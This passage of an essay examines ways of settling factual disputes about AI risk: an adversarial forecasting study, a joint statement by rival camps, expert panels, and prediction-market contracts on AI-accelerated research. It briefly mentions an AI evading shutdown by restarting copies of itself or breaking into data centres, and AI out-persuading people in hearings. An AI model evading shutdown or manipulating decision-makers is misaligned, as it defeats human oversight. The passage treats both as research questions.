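Only 22 people took part, and they spent just ten minutes on most questions, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. But the last two rows would matter to anyone running a science court. Ten participants thought very fast economic growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. The two sides could therefore agree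 on a claim about growth but draw opposite conclusions from it, so a statement list should record what each side thinks a fact implies.

The two groups split most widely over the safety researchers' opinions because they trusted different people. If three of the five safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' best crux was whether the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction would reach 5%. Talbott doubted that the science court could find neutral judges, and in this dispute each side would discount judges from the other's profession. Kantrowitz would have picked judges from a neighbouring field, who might do better, but the project didn't test them.

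Sceptics would also need to see an enormous amount of harm to change their minds. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two events by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 1.3%. The concerned group's median forecast on a question about such events was 37% when participants spent ten minutes on it, but 17% on a version they considered for about an hour. The two versions may have been worded differently, and some participants may have decided on reflection that early disasters would force governments to act. Either way, a difference that large is a reason not to give much weight to a single conditional forecast.

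Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find stronger cruxes and suggest several reasons why they didn't. One is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a greater than 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The researchers also considered each question separately, although several alarming events in the same decade might persuade people who wouldn't be persuaded by any one of them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project found even the best crux ambiguous. It was unclear whether an AI system could count as evading shutdown by restarting copies of itself or would need to break into secure computing centres, which is far harder.

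### Agreement over a thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, and this produced the project's most surprising agreement. "Severe harm" in the table means AI causing extinction, the loss of half the world's population or very low average well-being.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
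| Severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No severe harm by 3023 | 70% | 60% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptical and concerned groups disagreed less about whether AI would eventually do severe harm than about when. Sceptics expected a long delay between AI that could do most mental work and AI that could run the world, because robots would lag behind and some important tasks would still need people. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist but not be in wide use by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

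Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, as participants acknowledged. Even where the groups' totals were similar, the concerned group worried far more about extinction. But a legislator could use the first row straight away. People who differed more than a hundredfold on the risk of catastrophe agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at most mental work this century, so opponents of safety rules can't cite these sceptics as saying that such AI is a fantasy. Mazur's small trials had similarly found that opposing experts disagreed about less than they expected, though on much less speculative subjects.

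Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to broader worldviews. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this last difference followed from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the failure to persuade a group of excellent forecasters is strong evidence against the concerned group's argument. But superforecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so their resistance to an argument about AI is weaker evidence than their general record suggests.

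The project measured only whether the participants changed their minds. Mazur had hoped that a science court would help people who hadn't taken a side, but nobody tested whether reading the exchanges left outsiders better informed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) tries to help such people without bringing opponents together. Its software extracts the main arguments about AI risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and identifies where they diverge. Like the adversarial collaboration, the paper finds that people disagree mostly about causes and predictions, and much less about morals. This is encouraging for science courts, which can deal only with factual claims. The software also costs far less than eight weeks of paid debate, but it can't press a podcast guest to replace a vague claim with a precise one.

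The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have run a second round, and its LEAP panel surveys people regularly but doesn't have opponents question each other. Most of the study's questions resolve by the end of 2030, when we will learn which group forecast the decade better. That result won't settle whether the group's forecasts for 2100 deserve more trust.

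### Two rival camps write a joint statement

Some opponents have found common ground without an organiser. Two widely read accounts of AI's future came out in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI systems automating AI research and transforming the world within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained in their newsletter of the same name why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

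In November the two camps nevertheless published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It opens with how their expectations differ, but most of it is about what they agree on. Both camps think that AI's economic effect will be comparable to the internet's, that AI systems may still be failing at routine tasks in 2029, and that nobody has worked out how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They also agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself or improve itself without anyone watching, that developers should be open about their work and accept independent audits, and that governments should be able to track what AI companies are doing.

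A science court referee would have asked what "comparable to the internet" means in dollars or percentage points of growth, and would have required a list of disputed claims as careful as the list of agreed ones. The referee would also have removed the policy recommendations, because Kantrowitz's first rule limits the court to facts. That would have left out what may be the article's most useful point for a legislator, that people with opposite forecasts support the same audits.

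Five people wrote the article and chose its topics themselves, so they could avoid any that would have embarrassed them. They also can't speak for everyone in the debate. No AI company took part, and a company might refuse to accept claims that these five accepted easily. But the article shows that prominent opponents will sign shared claims without a formal procedure, and anyone organising a hearing could start from their list.

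### Expert panels

The main alternative to a hearing is a panel of experts who review the evidence and write a single report. Many people want an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for one in 2023.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains how the IPCC deals with disagreement. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors to balance regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly to look for wording they can all accept, rather than voting, and outside reviewers check the drafts. If the authors can't agree, the report may describe the competing interpretations. It also uses standard terms for uncertainty, each of which stands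 for a range of probability.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, had 96 authors led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, including advisers nominated by 30 countries. It reported that experts disagreed widely about whether people could lose control of AI, with some finding this implausible and others likely. Its summary did not say how many experts held each view or what evidence would change their minds. The second edition, published in February 2026, also notes disagreements among experts. Bommasani considers the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. He points out that the report was written to identify existing consensus, and that forming a new one would be a separate job, too large to add to a report that already takes over a hundred people many months.

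The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members are to report every year without prescribing policy. This mandate is close to Kantrowitz's separation of facts from decisions, but the panel has no opposing advocates. Bommasani thought the panel's exact function was still unclear and that President Trump's speech to the UN that September might have endangered it.

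Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, build consensus. More than 16,000 people from many countries and branches of the field attended in 2024, and policymakers respect its reputation. He thinks the international AI summits are too political for this, and contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris's call in 2023 to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" with her successor J.D. Vance's announcement in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Governments have less influence over NeurIPS than over the summits, but companies have more, since they supply much of its money and some of its leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage these conflicts of interest as it does when reviewing papers. That may be optimistic, because a consensus on AI regulation could cost those companies far more than a rejected paper.

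A good panel can cover a whole field, while a science court takes one question at a time. A panel can also give each view roughly the weight it has among experts. The adversarial collaboration had 11 people on each side because the organisers chose that number, so the even split is not a measure of expert opinion. Panel members also have no client, so they have less reason than advocates to leave out inconvenient evidence.

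But a panel can hide a large disagreement behind a word that everyone accepts. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means a probability between 0 and 33%. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Both could sign a report that called such a catastrophe "unlikely" by 2100, although the second estimate is more than 160 times the first. The IPCC has narrower terms, such as "exceptionally unlikely" for anything up to 1%, but the concerned group would refuse to sign a report that used that term. Authors who have to agree on wording will tend to choose the vaguer term.

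Readers of a panel's report don't see the members question each other. The final text looks the same whether a member dropped an objection because the evidence resolved it or because they were tired of arguing. Publishing signed dissents helps, as does asking each member for a probability and printing the whole range.

Bommasani warns that several bodies working in parallel could fragment a consensus, because its value depends on the field presenting a single position. Hearings don't have this weakness, because if two science courts on the same question produced different lists, readers could compare them to see which agreements depended on who took part.

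## Using courts and markets together to track AI evidence

People have been suggesting ways to combine betting markets with hearings since 1990, though mostly with other subjects than AI in mind.

### What people have proposed

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed "idea futures", which are betting markets on disputed scientific questions. He wanted scientists to back strong claims with at least a token bet, and journalists to report the odds as the current consensus. The paper mentions science courts in a single sentence, as one of several earlier ideas for reform. But Hanson's markets also need something like a court, because a scientific dispute doesn't end as clearly as a horse race. Each market has a named judging organisation, which studies the question on an agreed date and gives a verdict. The verdict can be a percentage, so if the judges are 98% in favour of a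 claim, a $1 contract on it pays 98 cents.

The judges' fee comes out of the traders' stakes. If the stakes are too small, Hanson would hold an "audit lottery". Suppose a hearing costs $200,000, traders have staked $10,000, and the judges may take 10%. The whole $10,000 goes into a lottery with a 1 in 200 chance of paying $2 million. If it pays out, every contract is worth 200 times as much, and 10% of the money pays for the hearing. If it doesn't, the contracts are worthless and no hearing takes place. Apart from the fee, traders' average winnings stay the same, so they still have a reason to predict the verdict correctly.

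The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes a similar design in *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024) and credits it to Hanson. A community starts with a way of making judgements that everyone trusts but that is slow and expensive. It opens markets on what each judgement would be. In perhaps 99.99% of cases, it never asks for the judgement, and either cancels the trades or settles them based on the market price. In the remaining cases, it gets the judgement and pays the traders accordingly. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined a hierarchy of courts on this principle, each in effect a market on how the next court up would rule.

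These designs save money by rarely holding hearings, but without a hearing there is no record of anyone's reasons. Someone who only wants a quick ruling might not need that record, while a legislator trying to understand the evidence on AI would need hearings on at least the most important questions.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a science court on AI risk. The closest proposal may be *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out an audit for claims about AGI. Part of the audit is identifying who has a material interest in the answer. The author applies the audit to a simplified claim about AGI and concludes that nobody could publicly settle the claim as worded. The author admits having a stake in that conclusion, since a later argument in the paper about governance depends on it. An article in Lawfare calls for courts inside AI companies,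 but those courts would interpret the rules that models follow.

At an ordinary hearing on 5 October 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the worst case. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was acceptable. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was either. The council was also considering several bills, including one for a city-run "kill switch". A science court would have left out the bills and had Coxon and Dwyer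 question each other.

### Sorting the evidence on AI-assisted research

The claim that AI is substantially speeding up AI research is a good test of how a court and a market could work together. The evidence here is real, but the statement list and contracts are invented because no court has considered the claim.

The claim isn't ready for a hearing. In *Who Wants Stricter Rules?*, Constantin quotes a version of the procedure that Kantrowitz published in 1979, which requires every statement to be a result, or an anticipated result, of experiments or observations. The claim includes no number for "substantially", no company and no period.

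Several measurements from 2026 are more specific. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work. The company's September system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, found no sustained twofold acceleration. Two months later, METR estimated how fast Anthropic's capability index was growing, and OpenAI's own measurements followed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

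A referee might sort these findings as follows.

| Likely status | Statement |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 1. Anthropic's models rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. |
| Accepted | 2. Since October 2025 Anthropic's index has grown at about 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). |
| Accepted | 3. OpenAI found a smaller increase on a similar metric. |
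| Disputed | 4. Researchers from outside Anthropic would also find that Claude led at least 20% of the work. |
| Disputed | 5. AI assistance caused at least half of the increase in Anthropic's growth rate. |
| Disputed | 6. OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat in 2026. |
| Present data cannot settle | 7. Faster research will make each new generation of models arrive sooner than the last. |

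Real advocates might sort them differently, but the exercise already removes one apparent contradiction. An advocate on either side could accept both METR's "about twice as fast" and the system card's "no sustained twofold acceleration", because METR's interval runs from well below two to well above it, and the system card came out earlier and referred to *sustained* acceleration.

The first statement is easy to accept because it describes only the models' output. The main dispute is whether the ratings were right, so that question needs its own statement.

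### Two contracts

Prediction markets also require an "anticipated result" of an observation, so disputed statements from a science court can become contracts with little rewriting. The table shows statements 4 and 5 rewritten as contracts.

| | Ratings contract | Cause contract |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claude led at least 20% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 | AI assistance caused at least half of the increase in Anthropic's growth rate |
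| Evidence | Outside researchers rate a random sample of 400 pieces of work by Anthropic's definition of "leads", without seeing the models' ratings | Written evidence, company records and cross-examination at a public hearing |
| Who decides | Auditors count the ratings | Five judges each give a probability, and the court takes the median |
| Payout | $1 if the share is 20% or more, otherwise nothing | 1 cent for each percentage point, so 70 cents if the median is 70% |
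| Deadline | 30 June 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| If Anthropic refuses access | The exchange returns all stakes | The hearing goes ahead without the records |

The ratings contract doesn't need a court unless someone challenges the audit. If Claude led 26% of the work, a random sample of 400 would show less than 20% only about three times in 1,000, so sampling error is unlikely to decide the result. Anthropic could still cancel the contract by refusing access. The price would therefore show the chance of yes if the audit took place, and the exchange could list another contract on whether the audit would take place.

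The cause contract does need judges, because nobody can rerun the year without AI. The referee would first have to define "half". The index's growth rate rose by 0.9 times its earlier level, so attributing at least half of that rise to AI means claiming that the index would have grown at no more than 1.45 times the earlier rate without AI assistance. Useful evidence would include records of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to experiments. A trial in which Anthropic withdrew Claude from some randomly chosen projects would be better still.

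The cause contract's price would be a forecast of how the five judges will rule, so if traders thought the judges were biased towards Anthropic, they would bet on a biased ruling. Hanson suggests spending part of the judges' fee on contracts that pay them if a later panel, with more time and money, upholds their verdict. That would give the judges a reason to care what a more thorough panel would think, but only if traders believe a later panel will meet.

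### Which disputes deserve a hearing

Hearings take a lot of experts' time. In the hearing at Berkeley on the Love Canal waste dump, the geneticist Beverly Paigen and the biochemist William Havender met over several weeks, with graduate students as the technical panel. According to Constantin, they agreed on 11 statements and clarified their remaining disagreements. At that rate, a sponsor could run only a few hearings a year on AI.

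Market prices could help the sponsor choose which statement should get a hearing. If a price *p* is a well-calibrated probability, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the most that a hearing could lower it. That is 0.25 for a contract trading at 50 cents and 0.0475 for one at 95 cents, so a hearing could improve the first forecast by about five times as much. The sponsor should also check how high each advocate ranked the statement, because some uncertain questions don't matter to anyone.

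Settling some disputes takes data more than argument. The quickest way to settle statement 6 would be for OpenAI to publish results for each task, and settling statement 4 would take an audit. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* notes that experts' predictions about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control differ widely, and suggests that policymakers treat such disagreement as a reason to seek faster ways to produce evidence.

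Prices could also show when people distrust the judges. Hanson notes that if the same claim has consistently different odds under different judges, traders must think at least one set of judges is biased. A sponsor could list the cause contract twice, letting sceptics nominate the judges for one listing and worried researchers nominate them for the other. Prices of 35 and 65 cents would mean that the outcome depended largely on who sat on the panel, and the organisers should then find judges both sides accept before spending money on a hearing.

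The market and the court might properly disagree, because they use different evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a legal system that makes people throw out "perfectly good" evidence, such as rumours or a defendant's shifty manner. Excluding such evidence produces facts that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand, but it makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, which Cotra puts at about 80 years before anything like a consensus. Traders can use the evidence that science excludes, so if the contract on statement 5 traded at 75 cents while the judges reported that nobody had proved the claim, a legislator could reasonably believe both. Someone deciding whether to prepare for faster progress would give more weight to the price, and someone drafting a law that has to survive a court challenge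 would rely more on the hearing.

### Where the evidence would come from, and who would pay

Anthropic holds most of the evidence on statements 4 and 5. METR's evaluators could testify and answer prepared questions about material they can't publish. For example, the referee might ask whether anything in the redacted records contradicts statement 5, and METR would answer yes, no or partly. Anthropic would have to agree to such questions in advance.

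Evaluators who give evidence shouldn't also be judges, and they shouldn't trade, since they would be insiders. A court could pick the raters for an audit at random from a list both advocates approved, so that the company can't choose its own reviewers.

A company also needs a reason to take part, because the side that is winning a policy fight usually stays away. Constantin's proposal about research misconduct offers a possible answer. A professional association would publish a list of its members, let anyone start an investigation under its rules, and remove members who refused to cooperate. AI companies might similarly join an association and commit to hearings before knowing the questions. But expulsion is a threat only if customers, insurers or governments care about membership, and at first they would have no reason to.

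The markets would be cheap. With Hanson's formula and *b* at 10,000, a sponsor who opened both contracts at 50 cents would lose at most $13,863 in total, assuming a yes-or-no payout. The audit and the hearing would cost far more, because several experts would need to spend weeks on them.

Arthur Diamond complained that he couldn't see how a donor would distribute research money through such a market. Hanson (1995) answered in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* by following one project through three funding systems. His original paper has a simpler example. A foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. A laboratory spends about $300,000 to measure it, buys contracts before announcing the result, and makes $400,000 when the price moves. The foundation doesn't have to decide which laboratory should get a grant.

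This could work for AI questions that outsiders can study, such as how well publicly available models do research tasks. It wouldn't pay for evidence on statement 5, because no independent laboratory can access Anthropic's records, however large the subsidy. A government, a foundation or a charge on all the large AI companies would have to fund that evidence, and whoever paid shouldn't choose the question alone.

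### Agreeing in advance what to do

A government or company could promise beforehand to act on the results, which would make it harder to explain away an inconvenient finding. For example, Anthropic might agree to give outside evaluators more time to test each new model if the judges put the probability of statement 5 above 60%.

But it also gives people a reason to distort the finding. A company could trade to keep a price below the threshold. The harm to the hearing might be worse. An advocate who loses nothing by accepting a true statement will often accept it, but if acceptance would trigger an expensive duty, the company's advocate will dispute everything, and the list of accepted claims will shrink to almost nothing. The other side would have the opposite incentive and might refuse to soften an exaggerated claim.

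A better design would tie major actions to results that neither advocates nor traders control, such as the audit's count. Prices would trigger only minor actions. If the average price over 30 days stayed between 30 and 70 cents, the court would schedule a hearing. Someone who manipulated that price would at worst cause an unnecessary hearing or delay a useful one. Buterin makes a similar division when he calls the market the engine and some trusted judgement outside the market the steering wheel.

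Companies would have a reason to distort even the audit. If a duty began when Claude led 20% of the work, managers could avoid it by putting a person nominally in charge of more projects. The auditors would need to sample work from before the company knew about the rule, or occasionally change what they measured.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters could make small markets practical. Buterin expects AI systems to give reasonable estimates even in a market with $10 of trading, which is far too little to attract a skilled person. A science court could then have a market price for every disputed statement.

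The comparisons with people are encouraging, though many are old. On ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public 0.121. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that the best language models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't. Those models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

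Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report a newer test in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) let six leading models trade with real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 30.8% of its stake on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. The large difference between the exchanges suggests that poor forecasting wasn't the only cause of the losses. Even a good forecaster can lose money by trading at the wrong time or betting too much at once.

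Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, of the company Devnull, therefore built a benchmark that ignores profits and subtracts the AI system's Brier score from that of the market price. If the price was 60 cents, the system said 80% and the event happened, the result is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 in the system's favour. The results in the paper's first version come from simulations, but its calculation of how long a fair test takes is useful. Detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. A court that produced 20 resolved contracts a year would need more than 17 years to detect even the 0.02 advantage. Sponsors would therefore have to judge AI forecasters on other subjects and hope that the skill carried over.

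Software traders can be built to stay out of markets they know little about. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier market of trading bots that predicted with 89.4% accuracy whether studies would replicate. But the bots bet on only about a third of the studies, because the rest were too unlike those in their training data. If the bots abstained from most statements about AI risk, the sponsor would know which statements to pay human forecasters to assess.

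Many AI traders could also give a false impression of agreement. A thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake, but the price will look as if a thousand people had checked the evidence independently. On statement 5, some traders might be versions of Claude forecasting a ruling about Anthropic.

### AI systems as advocates

AI systems could also argue the two sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated whether a factual claim was true. A human judge first gave an opinion and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, then questioned the debaters over three rounds and gave a final verdict. In the comparison condition, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. In both conditions, the AI had relevant sources to cite.

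The paper concluded that debate helped. This supports Kantrowitz's belief in cross-examination, but the paper compared debate with a weak alternative, a lone adviser who had to argue for an assigned answer. Such an adviser will mislead the judge whenever the answer is wrong, and there is no opponent to point out the mistake. A harder test would compare debate with an adviser who tries to be accurate, as the members of a good expert panel do.

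AI has also become much more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The results don't show that AI is better at persuading people of true things. If one side in a hearing had a much better model than the other, the audience might follow the model rather than the evidence. A company defending its own safety record could well have the best model at the hearing, and a human advocate could read out what the model wrote.

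Hearings that end in a vote by non-experts would be the most vulnerable. In an interview with Undark, Pamuk described a science court in which randomly selected citizens hear from scientists on both sides of a policy and then choose a side. This addresses the complaint that experts have too much power, but it also means that each side's only aim is to persuade a dozen or so laypeople.

A statement list is harder to corrupt, because a claim is listed as accepted only if an opposing expert agrees to it. That expert knows the subject, has time to check the sources and has a strong incentive to look for flaws. The debate champions in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were experts in arguing, so their defeat is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade a specialist to sign a false statement. Courts could reduce the danger further by taking evidence in writing, giving both sides the same model,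 and recording each judge's probabilities before and after the oral arguments. If the probabilities changed a lot without any new evidence, readers would have reason to be suspicious.

AI systems might be most useful for drafting the lists before the hearing. The software in *Why They Disagree* breaks an argument into numbered premises and labels each one as factual, definitional or evaluative, and as stated or assumed. This is a large part of a referee's work in the first week. But in its analysis of the investor Marc Andreessen, the software labelled one premise as factual, that claims about AI destroying humanity are "extraordinary". No experiment could show whether a claim is extraordinary, and the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether these claims are, so a human referee would need to check every label.
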